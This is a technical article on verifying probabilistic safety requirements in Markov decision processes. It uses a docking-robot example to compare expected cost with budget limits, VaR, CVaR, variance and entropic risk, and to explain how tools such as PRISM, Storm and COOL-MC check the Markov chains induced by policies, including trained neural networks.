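# Verifying Probabilistic Safety Requirements in Markov Decision Processes from the Full Cost Distribution

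## Markov decision processes, policies and what an expected cost hides

Probabilistic model checking calculates, from a mathematical model of a system, how likely the system is to behave as its designers require. The models describe systems that move from state to state partly by chance and partly by decision, such as a robot with unreliable wheels, a protocol on a lossy wireless link, or an airbag controller whose parts sometimes fail. The field grew out of algorithms from the 1980s for checking randomised programs. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, survey its applications since then, from Bluetooth to pacemakers. Engineers of safety-critical systems can use the calculated results directly, because technical standards set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and engineers have to show that a design stays below them.

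Many requirements concern a cost that accumulates while the system operates, such as time, energy or money. Analysts usually compute its expected value, the probability-weighted average over all possible runs. That average can be low even when a few runs have very high costs, and safety requirements tend to concern those runs. Checking these requirements takes the whole probability distribution of the cost.

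### A robot that has to dock

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a set of available actions in each state. At each step, an action is chosen, and the next state is then drawn at random with probabilities specified by the model. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state. Each action also has a nonnegative cost.

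Suppose a robot has to reach its docking station, and the model has three states: *start*, *stuck* and *docked*. At *start* the robot can take *long*, a detour that costs 7 and always leads to *docked*, or *short*, which costs 4 and leads to *docked* with probability 0.9 and to *stuck* with probability 0.1. At *stuck* it can *retry*, which costs 10 and leads to *docked* or back to *stuck* with probability 0.5 each, so it may retry any number of times. It can also call a *tow*, which costs 22 and always leads to *docked*. The designers require that the probability of the total cost exceeding 36 be at most 0.01.

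A run is one complete history of the system, with its states and actions in order. For example, *start, short, stuck, retry, docked* is a run. Its cost is the sum of the costs along the way, 4 + 10 = 14. Its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, provided the robot was certain to choose *short* and then *retry*. A run therefore has a definite probability only once the way the robot makes its choices is fixed.

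A policy is a rule for making the choices in an MDP. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, so it gives the same action every time the robot is at *stuck*. A policy with memory may also use the history, for example by counting failed attempts. Some policies choose between actions at random, but the four below do not. Once a policy fixes every choice, only the random transitions remain, and the result is a Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state.

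Four policies for the robot will be enough:

| Policy | What the robot does | Needs memory? | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | takes *short*; if stuck, retries until it docks | no | 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.0 |
| B | takes *short*; if stuck, retries once, then calls a tow | yes | 4 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.5 × 22) = 6.1 |
| C | takes *short*; if stuck, calls a tow at once | no | 4 + 0.1 × 22 = 6.2 |
| D | takes *long* | no | 7 |

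The 20 in the row for A is the expected cost x of retrying from *stuck* until the robot reaches *docked*. The first attempt costs 10 and, with probability 0.5, leaves the robot in *stuck*, where the expected remaining cost is again x. So x = 10 + 0.5x, which gives x = 20. (Retrying forever is possible but has probability zero.) B needs memory because it acts differently on its first and second visits to *stuck*.

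### The cheapest policy on average fails the requirement

Policy A has the lowest average cost of the four, and no other policy on this model has a lower one. Its runs cost 4 with probability 0.9, 14 with probability 0.05, 24 with 0.025, 34 with 0.0125, 44 with 0.00625, and so on, with the probability halving for each further 10. The total exceeds 36 exactly when *short* fails and three retries then fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125. The requirement allows at most 0.01, so A violates the requirement.

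The other three pass. B's most expensive run costs 4 + 10 + 22 = 36, which equals the limit but does not exceed it. C never costs more than 26, and D always costs 7.

A has an expected cost of 6.0, but no single run costs very close to that. The expected cost is useful for predicting the total over many runs. Ten thousand dockings will cost about 60,000, and someone who cares only about that total should choose A. A robot that docks once incurs the cost of just one run. Suppose the costs are minutes and the robot is carrying a blood sample that spoils after 36 minutes. In the expected cost, the difference between a 34-minute run and a 44-minute run is only ten minutes multiplied by a small probability. But those ten minutes destroy the sample, whereas a 34-minute run is only a nuisance to the hospital.

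Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng argue in *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking* that an expected value can mask "high-risk, low-probability events". In their example, a robot crosses a map with two kinds of bad ground. Mud costs a fixed 3 per step. Ground littered with nails usually costs the normal 1, but with probability 0.2 the robot incurs a cost of 5. A step over nails therefore averages at most 2, so anyone minimising the average has a reason to prefer nails to mud. They computed one policy that minimises expected cost and another that minimises the average cost of the worst 30 percent of runs (the conditional value-at-risk at level 0.7), and the two policies took different routes. *Semismooth Newton Methods for Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is motivated by the same problem, and replaces the expected value in the standard equations with more general measures of risk.

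Adding a penalty K to every run that passes 36 includes the harm in the expected cost. For the docking robot, A's expected cost becomes 6.0 + 0.0125K against 6.1 for B, so B is the better choice once K is above 8. But somebody has to pick K, and the threshold of 8 has no visible connection with the 0.01 that the designers asked for. If they had allowed 0.02, policy A would have been acceptable, but a penalty of 10 would still have made B the better choice.

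### What PRISM and Storm compute

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that do such calculations on models too large to work out by hand. Two of the most widely used are PRISM and Storm, both open source. PRISM's developers say work on it began in 1998 at Birmingham, and they count more than 400 case studies (PRISM, 2024). Storm has been in development since 2012, at first at RWTH Aachen University.

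The user supplies two things, a description of the model and a property to check. Storm accepts models in PRISM's own language, among others. Costs go by the name of "rewards" in PRISM even when nobody wants more of them, a habit that the developers attribute, in PRISM's *Costs and rewards*, to the classical literature on MDPs. For the docking robot a typical query would be

`R{"cost"}min=? [ F "docked" ]`

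which asks for the smallest expected total cost, over all policies, up to the first arrival at *docked*.

The tool first explores the model from its starting state to build the set of reachable states and the table of transition probabilities. It then analyses the graph's structure, for instance to find states from which the expected cost is infinite because the system might never reach its target. Finally, it numerically solves one equation per state, of the same kind as x = 10 + 0.5x but with a minimum over the available actions. At *stuck* the equation is x = min(10 + 0.5x, 22), and its solution is again 20, so retrying has a lower expected cost than the tow. Solvers use linear programming or one of several iterative methods. The tool returns a number or, if the property contains a bound, true or false.

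On request, the tool also returns a policy that attains this value. Here the value is 6.0 and the policy is A, the only one of the four that breaks the designers' requirement. This is still the correct answer to a standard query about expected cost. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* explains that the R operator concerns expected values, and the query did not include 36.

Volk and colleagues applied the same workflow to a model of moderate size, with about 22,500 states. It represents First Orchard, a cooperative children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Storm calculated that the highest achievable probability of winning is 0.6314 and that the average length of a game is between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, depending on how the players choose their fruit. These calculations take memory and time. Most of the techniques need the full model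 in memory, and Storm's developers describe the equation systems as "gigantic".

Testing takes much less effort than model checking, since a tester only runs the system, or a simulation of it, and watches what happens. But someone who watched a hundred runs of policy A would have a 28 percent chance (0.9875^100) of seeing none above 36, and might well conclude that the policy was fine. A model checker's equations account for every possible run, however rare. Kwiatkowska and Parker count this exhaustiveness among the method's key strengths and think it matters most when the model contains choices as well as chance.

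Choices complicate simulation because a random run of an MDP is not well defined until something picks the actions. If a user asks PRISM to simulate an MDP anyway, it picks actions uniformly at random and displays a warning. For the docking robot, this would give an expected cost of about 6.57, which is not the expected cost of any of the four policies.

The analysis is exhaustive only over the model. If *short* fails 10% of the time in the model and 12% in reality, the tool's answer will be exact for the model but not for the real robot.

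### One policy, every policy, or some policy

The question "Does the robot meet the requirement?" is ambiguous as long as the model still contains choices, partly because it is unclear whose choices they are. According to *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, an open choice in an MDP can represent the unknown behaviour of an environment, the order in which parallel components run, an unspecified part of the design, or a controller's decisions. The paper calls a policy an "adversary", a term that suits an unknown environment better than a docking robot.

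To check whether an existing policy meets a requirement, the analyst applies it to the MDP and checks the resulting Markov chain. For the docking robot, policy A fails and policies B, C and D pass. The same procedure can test a policy against a goal it was not designed for. Volk and colleagues took the policy that maximises the chance of winning First Orchard and computed the probability that it gets all the cherries before the raven arrives. The result was 0.773, compared with 0.912 for a policy aimed at getting the cherries.

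If the choices are outside the designer's control, the requirement has to hold under every policy. A tool can check this by finding the worst policy, without going through them one by one. For the docking robot, one policy worse than A is to take *short*, retry twice and only then call a tow. This costs 4 + 20 + 22 = 46 when both retries fail, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, twice the figure for A. The requirement therefore does not hold under every policy. A bound on the expected cost would not reveal this. Every policy for this robot has an expected cost between 6.0 and 7, so they all satisfy "expected cost at most 7", including the one that retries twice.

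That worst policy has to count its retries, so a search through memoryless policies alone would have stopped at A and reported 0.0125. Memoryless policies are enough for minimising an expected cost up to a goal, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker explain in an earlier chapter, also titled *Probabilistic Model Checking*. They no longer suffice once the property contains a limit. In the chapter's example, a robot on a grid has three steps to reach a target. If it arrives in a certain square after one step, its best move is east, which succeeds with probability 0.9. If it arrives in the same square after two steps, it must go west, because going east can no longer reach the target in time. The best move therefore depends on how many steps are left. Under a cost limit, it depends in the same way on how much more cost the limit allows.

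In synthesis, by contrast, the designer controls the choices and wants the tool to find a policy that meets the requirement. It is enough to find the lowest achievable probability of exceeding the cost limit and compare it with 0.01. For the docking robot the lowest value is 0, so a suitable policy exists, although the requirement fails when it has to hold for all policies. A 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues reports a clear recent trend away from checking fixed models and towards synthesis, above all in robotics. One of its cases is a planner for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks, whose policies beat the existing hand-designed ones in a real-world trial. In another, researchers synthesised an attacker's best sequence of calls to a banking interface for working out a customer's PIN.

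Minimizing only the chance of overspending does not single out one policy. B, C and D all reduce that chance to zero, so a solver could return any of them, although D's expected cost is 0.9 higher than B's. A designer who also cares about expected cost has to combine both demands in one problem and look for a low expected cost among the policies that respect the limit.

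## Writing a safety requirement about the distribution of costs

The designers of the docking robot limited the probability that the total cost exceeds 36. They could have written other requirements about the same distribution, and a policy can meet one of them and fail another. In the formulas below, X is the total cost of a run under a fixed policy, and it is infinite if the run never reaches the goal.

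### Limits on a probability

The simplest safety requirement does not mention cost at all. It names a hazard, such as a collision, and limits the probability of ever reaching it:

P(the run reaches the hazard) ≤ p

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), on which the property languages of PRISM and Storm build, has an operator P for such limits. Suppose the designers regard getting stuck as a hazard in itself and tolerate it in 5 percent of runs. They would write

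`P<=0.05 [ F "stuck" ]`

where F means "eventually". Policies A, B and C all reach *stuck* with probability 0.1, so they fail, and only D passes. This requirement makes no distinction between a robot that frees itself on the first retry and one that is stuck for hours.

A budget requirement, also called a chance constraint, brings in the cost:

P(X > b) ≤ p

For the docking robot b is 36 and p is 0.01. An equivalent demand is that the robot dock within a cost of 36 with probability at least 0.99, which fits the shape of a PCTL formula:

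`P>=0.99 [ F{cost<=36} "docked" ]`

The braces are there for readability and are not part of the syntax. The original PCTL can limit only the number of steps, and the notation for cost limits differs between tools. In plain PCTL, `F<=36` allows the robot 36 actions, and policy A almost never needs that many. A still fails when the limit applies to cost.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

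Designers can also fix the probability and ask for the cost. The value-at-risk (VaR), or quantile, at level α is the smallest cost v such that a run costs at most v with probability at least α:

VaR_α(X) = min { v : P(X ≤ v) ≥ α }

Policy A's runs cost at most 34 with probability 0.9875 and at most 44 with probability 0.99375, so its VaR at level 0.99 is 44. Requiring VaR at level 1−p to be at most b is equivalent to the budget requirement P(X > b) ≤ p. But a designer who knows the VaR is 44 also knows how far a lower limit would have to rise for A to pass.

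At level 0.9, A's VaR is 4, because exactly 90 percent of its runs cost 4 and the stuck runs all lie in the remaining 10 percent. B and C have the same VaR for the same reason. If the tow cost 22,000 instead of 22, C's VaR at this level would still be 4.

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst 1−α share of runs. For A at level 0.9, the worst 10% are the stuck runs. They cost 4 for the failed *short* plus an average of 20 for the retries, so the CVaR is 24.

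Level 0.99 takes more care. The runs of A that cost more than 44 have a probability of only 0.00625, and they cost 64 on average. The runs that cost exactly 44 have a probability of another 0.00625, and only 0.00375 of that is needed to fill up the worst 1 percent. A single cost with positive probability is called an atom, and the definition of CVaR has to split the atom at 44. With v = VaR_α(X), it is

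CVaR_α(X) = [ P(X > v) · E(X | X > v) + (1 − α − P(X > v)) · v ] / (1 − α)

For A this gives (0.00625 × 64 + 0.00375 × 44) / 0.01 = 56.5. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) states the formula in terms of the worst share and works through a smaller case. Costs of 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 20, 35, 25, 5 and 15 percent. The worst 40 percent consists of the 15 percentage points at 9, the 5 at 8 and 20 of the 25 at 7, so the CVaR at level 0.6 is 7.875.

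People often describe CVaR more loosely, as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues do too, although their formula, which averages VaR over all levels from α to 1, is correct for distributions with atoms. Taken literally, the description gives 6 for policy A at level 0.9, which is the ordinary expected cost, because the VaR is 4 and every run costs at least 4. At level 0.99, where the VaR is 44, it gives 54, while averaging only the runs that cost more than 44 gives 64.

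The loose version can also move in the wrong direction. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) show this in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* with a payoff, where low values are bad. With probability 1/2 the payoff is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is 2. As the "worst share" grows from 50 percent towards 100, it includes better outcomes, so its average should rise, but the usual formula for continuous distributions makes it fall.

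### Variance and entropic risk

Variance, E[(X − E[X])²], measures how far costs spread around their mean. Entropic risk gives expensive runs exponentially more weight:

ρ_θ(X) = (1/θ) · ln E[ e^(θX) ], with θ > 0

For θ close to 0 this is close to the expected cost, and it grows with θ. The four policies compare as follows.

| Policy | P(X > 36) | VaR, 0.9 | VaR, 0.99 | CVaR, 0.9 | CVaR, 0.99 | Variance | Entropic risk, θ = 0.05 |
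|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0125 | 4 | 44 | 24 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 10.3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 36 | 25 | 36 | 51.8 | 8.1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 43.6 | 7.7 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7.0 |

Variance ranks the four policies sensibly here, but it penalizes a policy for unexpectedly low costs as well as high ones. Suppose a gate on the detour is open half of the time, and D costs 3 instead of 7 when it is open. No run costs more than before, yet the variance rises from 0 to 4. The robot could bring it back to 0 by wasting 4 units whenever it found the gate open. Meggendorfer also objects that variance can reward deliberately poor performance in good situations.

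A solver can compute entropic risk state by state, without tracking the cost so far, because e^(θX) is a product with one factor per step. Choosing θ is difficult because it has no direct meaning as a probability or a cost. It also depends on the units, so someone who switches from minutes to seconds has to divide θ by 60. Policy A's entropic risk is sensitive to this choice, and goes from 10.3 at θ = 0.05 to infinity at about θ = 0.069. Each further retry halves the probability of a run but multiplies e^(θX) by e^(10θ), so the sum diverges once θ is that large.

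### What each measure leaves out

In the table, VaR at level 0.9 ranks D last, although D is the only policy with no risk. VaR does not depend on costs beyond the chosen quantile. Meggendorfer quotes an older verdict from finance that VaR is "seductive, but dangerous", and gives a small MDP in which one action is optimal for VaR no matter how long its costly branch becomes.

VaR is also sensitive to small errors in the model when the level equals the cumulative probability at an atom. If *short* succeeded with probability 0.899 instead of 0.9, C's VaR at level 0.9 would jump from 4 to 26, but its CVaR would still be 26.

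CVaR takes the size of the worst costs into account, but the result depends heavily on the level. At 0.9, A looks slightly safer than B, because retrying costs less on average than a tow. At 0.99, B looks much safer, because A's rare long series of retries now dominate the average. The order switches at a level of about 0.958, and the model gives a designer no basis for choosing a level above or below that.

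A CVaR limit is also not, by itself, a limit on a failure probability. Policy A satisfies the requirement "CVaR at level 0.9 at most 25" even though its cost exceeds 36 too often, while policy C fails it despite never costing more than 26. For a nonnegative cost, this requirement guarantees only that the probability of exceeding 36 is below about 0.07 (0.1 × 25/36), and the designers asked for 0.01.

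Setting α = 1 − p ties the level to the designers' probability. CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, so any policy whose CVaR at level 0.99 is at most 36 also meets the budget requirement. The converse does not hold. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between A and B exceeds 36 with probability 0.00625, which the requirement allows, but its CVaR at level 0.99 is 47.25. Whether the stricter limit is worth having depends on whether longer overruns do more harm. The blood sample is ruined at 37 minutes as surely as at 90, so a budget requirement fully describes that risk. If the cost is the length of a hospital's power cut in hours, longer overruns are worse, so CVaR is the better description.

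Limiting the worst possible cost would avoid the need to choose a level, but it is usually too pessimistic in a probabilistic model. Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out that the worst case when repeatedly flipping a fair coin is that it never lands heads, which has probability 0. Likewise, in Policy A's worst case, the robot retries forever. CVaR equals the expected cost at level 0 and moves towards this worst case as the level approaches 1.

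### Coherence

Researchers in finance have proposed four conditions for a reasonable measure of risk, and they call a measure coherent if it satisfies all of them. If one cost is never higher than another, its risk must not be higher. Adding a fixed amount to every cost must add the same amount to the risk. Multiplying every cost by a positive factor must multiply the risk by the same factor. The risk of two costs together must be no more than the sum of their separate risks.

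CVaR satisfies all four, but VaR fails the last one, for example when two robots follow policy C independently. At level 0.9, each robot has a VaR of 4, but the VaR of their combined cost is 30 because at least one of them gets stuck with probability 0.19. A budget of 8 for the pair would therefore be too low. The CVaR is 26 for each robot and 32.2 for their combined cost, which is less than the sum of 52.

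Variance fails the second condition because adding a fixed amount to the cost leaves it unchanged. The sum of the mean and the variance meets that condition but can violate the first. For the detour with the gate, the mean is 5 and the variance is 4, for a sum of 9. The original detour has a sum of only 7, even though its cost is never lower. Entropic risk fails the condition on doubling, which is the same problem with units described earlier.

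Elsayed-Aly and colleagues argue for optimising CVaR rather than VaR or mean-variance because the latter two are incoherent and so may be unsuitable for rational decisions. This argument is good when somebody has to add up risks across robots or departments, but weaker for a single robot with a hard limit. A budget requirement is a limit on VaR and so inherits its incoherence, but it is still the right requirement for the blood sample.

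### Putting the measure into a query

A model checker needs the measure in a form it can evaluate. The query in the last section, `R{"cost"}min=? [ F "docked" ]`, always returns an expected value. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues add a place for the measure. Their distributional query for a Markov chain has the form

R^{f(r)}_{=?} [ ψ ]

where r is the cost to add up, f is the measure (such as the mean, variance, most likely value, VaR or CVaR) and ψ says when to stop adding. For an MDP the query also has to say what to do about the choices. R^{CVaR₀.₉(cost)}_{min=?} [ F docked ] asks for the smallest CVaR at level 0.9 over all policies. For the docking robot the answer is 7, from policy D. The paper supports this optimisation only for the expected value and CVaR, but an analyst can take the resulting policy and evaluate any of the other measures on it.

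The stopping condition ψ is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events along a single run. For example, F (g₁ ∧ F g₂) means that the robot visits g₁ and, at that point or later, visits g₂. The condition ψ must be co-safe, which means that every run that satisfies it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo this. The example is co-safe because the task is complete once the robot has visited g₁ and then g₂. "Never enter the mud" is not co-safe, because no finite part of a run can establish it. The restriction gives a definite moment to measure the cost, which is the end of the shortest initial part of the run that establishes the formula. If that moment never comes, the cost is infinite.

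This lets an analyst ask about tasks with several stages, or about events other than success. In one of the paper's examples, the query returns the most likely number of packet collisions before a protocol delivers one of two messages, and the analyst compares that number with a limit. A later section explains how a tool obtains the whole distribution behind the number.

### Requirements on the distribution over states

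So far, "distributional" has referred to the distribution over the total costs of runs. In this literature, it can also describe requirements on the distribution over states at each step. Aghamov, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Model Checking Markov Chains as Distribution Transformers*, give an example: given today's weather, will there be a day with less than a 50 percent chance of rain? The question is about the sequence of forecasts μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, where each μᵢ lists the probability of every state on day i, rather than any one sequence of wet and dry days. Under a memoryless policy, each forecast and the transition probabilities determine the next forecast exactly.

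Such requirements suit large groups of identical systems, in which the probability of a state is roughly the share of the group in that state. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties*, consider a swarm of robots of which at least 90 percent must eventually reach a target, while at most 10 percent may be in a restricted area at any step. If the restricted area is a bridge that the robots cross a tenth at a time, each robot is certain to be on it at some point. A limit on the probability of ever reaching the bridge would therefore be violated, even though the limit on the share at each step is met.

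Neither PCTL nor PCTL*, its extension with freer combinations of temporal operators, can express this limit. Both can limit the share on the bridge at any one step. For example, `P<=0.1 [ X X X "bridge" ]`, where X means "at the next step", does so for step three. But the limit must hold at every step, which would take an infinitely long list of such formulas. Putting "always" in front of one formula does not help, because the operator P measures probabilities from the state that an individual run has reached. The formula would then require that no robot, wherever it is, has more than a 10 percent chance of being on the bridge shortly afterwards. A robot standing in front of the bridge breaks that condition, however few others are with it. Akshay and colleagues credit a 2006 paper by Beauquier and others with the proof that PCTL* is not expressive enough.

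Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, introduce a more expressive logic that can state distributional properties of MDPs and use conditional probabilities. One formula states that, with probability at least 0.1, the environment behaves in a way that gives the system more than a 0.4 chance of failing. An overall failure probability would average over the good and bad environments. They also show that no algorithm can check every formula of the logic, even on Markov chains, although two restricted versions are decidable. One of these allows only equalities between probabilities and comparisons with 1, and can be checked in polynomial time.

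Even very simple requirements on state distributions are hard to check. One example is whether a Markov chain ever reaches a distribution in which a given state has probability exactly 1/4. Checking this is at least as hard as the Skolem problem of deciding whether some power of a given matrix has a zero in its top left corner. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve that problem in general. Checking whether a state's probability always stays below a limit is at least as hard as a related open problem, the Positivity problem. The sequence of distributions can oscillate and come ever closer to the limit, so no number of computed steps is enough to determine what happens afterwards. By contrast, the probability of ever reaching a state can be computed in polynomial time.

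### Certificates for state distributions

Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *MDPs as Distribution Transformers*, get around this by searching for a proof of safety instead of deciding safety exactly. Their proof, or certificate, is a set of safe distributions that contains the initial distribution and where one step of the system from any distribution in the set leads to a distribution in the set. If such a set exists, the system can never leave it and so stays safe forever.

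The weather question shows how this works with two states. Suppose a rainy day follows a rainy day with probability 0.2 and a dry day with probability 0.9, and today's chance of rain is 0.55. If the chance on one day is r, then on the next it is 0.2r + 0.9(1 − r) = 0.9 − 0.7r. The forecasts run 0.55, 0.515, 0.54, 0.522 and so on. They seem to stay above 0.5, but a list of forecasts cannot prove it. The set of all r ≥ 0.5 is not a certificate, because it contains r = 1, which leads to 0.2. The smaller set 0.5 ≤ r ≤ 0.56 is one. It contains 0.55, everything in it is safe, and one step takes it to values between 0.508 and 0.55. So there will never be a day with less than a 50 percent chance of rain. (With only two states one could also solve the recurrence directly, which gets much harder as the number of states grows.)

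The main difficulty is finding extra conditions such as r ≤ 0.56, which was not part of the requirement. The 2023 algorithm sets up a fixed number of linear inequalities with unknown coefficients and uses a constraint solver to look for values that satisfy the three properties. It can search for the policy at the same time. If a memoryless policy and a certificate of this linear form exist, the algorithm finds them, given enough inequalities. If it finds nothing, the requirement may still hold. Some safe policies need memory, so this version cannot find them. In one three-state example, a policy can keep exactly a quarter of the probability in a given state only by randomising with odds that change at every step.

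The 2024 paper extends the method to requirements that the system eventually reach a target. It adds a function of the distribution that is never negative and falls by at least 1 per step until the target is reached, so the target must be reached after finitely many steps. In a large fleet of docking robots that follow policy A, let s be the share that is stuck. After the first action s is 0.1, and each further step halves it. The function 200s falls by 100s per step, which is more than 1 as long as more than 1 percent of the fleet is stuck. Since the function starts at 20, at least 99 percent of the robots will have docked within 20 further steps, though in fact it takes only four. The set s ≤ 0.1 is the safety part of the proof, and it shows that no more than a tenth of the fleet is ever stuck at once after the first action.

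*Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) goes further and covers requirements on recurring behaviour, for example that at least 90 percent of a swarm be in a target cell infinitely often. The prototype found a policy and a certificate for this requirement in 6 seconds on a 3 by 3 grid, 10 seconds on a 4 by 4 grid, and 303 seconds on a 5 by 5 grid. These models are tiny compared with First Orchard, which has 22,500 states. One inequality per certificate was enough in all the tests. With two allowed, the tool solved only 8 of the 12 benchmarks tried within five minutes.

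## Building the Markov chain that a policy induces

The measures in the last section apply to the total cost under a fixed policy. Calculating any of them requires the induced chain, which is the Markov chain that results from applying the policy to the MDP. Building this chain is mostly routine, but mistakes are easy to miss because a model checker returns precise numbers for any chain it receives, even one induced by a different policy.

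### Memoryless and randomised policies

Write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Under a memoryless policy π, the induced chain keeps the transitions and the cost of the chosen action π(s) and drops everything else:

P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′)

For policy A, this leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 out of *start* and 0.5 and 0.5 out of *stuck*, and it removes the detour and the tow from the model.

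A randomised policy has a probability π(a | s) for each action a in state s. The chain then averages the transitions of all the actions, weighted by these probabilities:

P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Suppose the robot takes *short* and, whenever it is stuck, retries with probability 0.8 and calls a tow with probability 0.2. From *stuck*, it docks with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and stays stuck with probability 0.4.

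Averaging the costs in the same way preserves the expected total cost, about 6.07, but distorts the tail of the distribution. Each step from *stuck* would cost 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 22 = 12.4, although no real step does. In the averaged chain, a run exceeds 36 as soon as it takes a third step from *stuck*, which has probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016, so the policy appears to violate the designers' limit of 0.01. With the actual costs, a robot that has failed two retries has spent 24, and if the third retry works, it docks with a total cost of 34. Only the other 60 percent of these runs exceed 36, so the true probability is 0.016 × 0.6 = 0.0096, which is within the limit.

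To get the cost distribution right, the chain needs a separate state for each pair of a state and an action the policy might draw there, such as (*stuck*, *retry*) and (*stuck*, *tow*), each with its own cost. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use the averaging formula without this refinement, which is enough because they only check the probability of certain events and don't add up costs.

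### Policies with memory

Policy B's action at *stuck* depends on its history, so the memory has to become part of the state. Each state of the chain is a pair (s, m) of an MDP state and a memory value. The policy picks its action from the pair, the MDP's probabilities determine the next state s′, and a fixed rule updates m. For B, the memory is a counter of the retries so far:

| From | Action | Cost | To |
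|---|---|---|---|
| (*start*, 0) | *short* | 4 | *docked* with 0.9, (*stuck*, 0) with 0.1 |
| (*stuck*, 0) | *retry* | 10 | *docked* with 0.5, (*stuck*, 1) with 0.5 |
| (*stuck*, 1) | *tow* | 22 | *docked* with 1 |

The state *docked* needs no counter because nothing happens afterwards, and the pair (*start*, 1) never occurs. This chain has only three routes. They cost 4, 14 and 36, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which confirms that B never exceeds 36.

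The chain stays finite as long as the memory has finitely many values. For a robot that retries up to n times before calling a tow, the chain needs n + 1 copies of *stuck*.

Suppose somebody has a record of B's states and actions but doesn't know about the counter. Two thirds of the recorded actions at *stuck* are retries and one third are tows, so B looks like a memoryless policy that randomises in those proportions. The chain for that randomised policy has the same expected cost as B's, exactly 6.1, so comparing average costs would not show that the reconstruction is wrong. But the randomised policy's cost exceeds 36 with probability 0.0074, whereas B's never does.

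### Tasks with several stages

The task can also require memory. In the last section, the formula F (g₁ ∧ F g₂) described a robot that has to visit g₁ and then g₂. If the robot starts in the middle cell, m, of a three-cell corridor with g₂ on the left and g₁ on the right, it has to go right from m the first time and left the second time. A rule based only on the current cell therefore cannot complete the task.

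A model checker handles this by translating the formula into a small automaton that tracks progress. Here it has three states: q₀ while the robot still has to visit g₁, q₁ while it still has to visit g₂, and q₂ when the task is complete. Each time the robot enters a cell, the automaton moves on if that cell is the one it is waiting for. (Visiting g₂ too early changes nothing.)

The tool then builds the product of the model and the automaton. Each state of the product is a pair of a cell and an automaton state. The automaton adds no choices or randomness, so the probabilities and costs stay the same. In the corridor, the robot passes through (m, q₀), (g₁, q₁), (m, q₁) and (g₂, q₂). The cost of the task is the cost of reaching any pair that contains q₂, so the algorithms for a single target apply.

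Elsayed-Aly and colleagues use this construction for both Markov chains and MDPs. Every policy on the original MDP corresponds to one on the product, and vice versa. The policy "right in (m, q₀), left in (m, q₁)" is memoryless on the product, but in the corridor it uses the automaton as its memory.

The automaton grows quickly when the stages can be completed in any order. In one case study, a drone has to cover three waypoints in any order with help from a human operator. The automaton needs one state for each subset of waypoints already covered, so it has 2³ = 8 states, and each additional waypoint doubles that number. The product for the drone has about 17,000 states.

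### Querying a trained network

The short descriptions of policies A to D specify the action for each state. A policy from reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error on a numerical reward, is usually a neural network, and nobody can read its actions from its weights. COOL-MC, a tool built around Storm, gets the actions by running the network once for each state. It starts with the initial state, converts it into the network's input format, and runs the network to get an action. It then adds to the chain every state that action can lead to, and repeats these steps for each new state until no more appear. COOL-MC then passes the chain to Storm, which checks the property.

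This procedure treats the network as a black box, so the network's size affects only the time a query takes. Gross and Spieker contrast this with earlier methods that analyse the network itself and do not scale well to many layers and neurons. COOL-MC still needs a model of the environment, written in PRISM's language, but it can generate states from this model as it goes, without building the whole MDP.

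Building only the reachable states can save a lot of memory. For policy D, the chain contains just *start* and *docked*, because the detour never leads to *stuck*. COOL-MC also skips states that are irrelevant to the property, so a chain built for one property may be useless for another. For example, to check whether the robot ever gets stuck, exploration can end at *stuck*, but the resulting chain leaves out the retries and tows needed to compute the total cost.

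The chain also doesn't show how the network behaves in states that the chain never reaches. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to copy the same optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Of these networks, 82 induced exactly the same chain and completed the five jobs with certainty. When the researchers tested five of these 82 on seven jobs, they succeeded with probabilities of 0, 0, 0.18, 0.94 and 1. Anyone who changes the model therefore has to rebuild the chain, even if the network stays the same.

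### Networks that choose at random

Many training methods produce networks that output a probability for each action and then sample an action. Gross and Spieker build the chain for such a policy by following every action with a positive probability and averaging the transitions. They compared this with two simpler methods. The first, which they call deterministic estimation, follows only the most probable action in each state. The second, which they call naive monolithic model checking, ignores the network and analyses the full MDP, which gives the best or worst result over all policies. They tested the methods on simplified PRISM versions of two Atari games and a grid world with moving obstacles.

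| Event | Most probable action only | Actual policy | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
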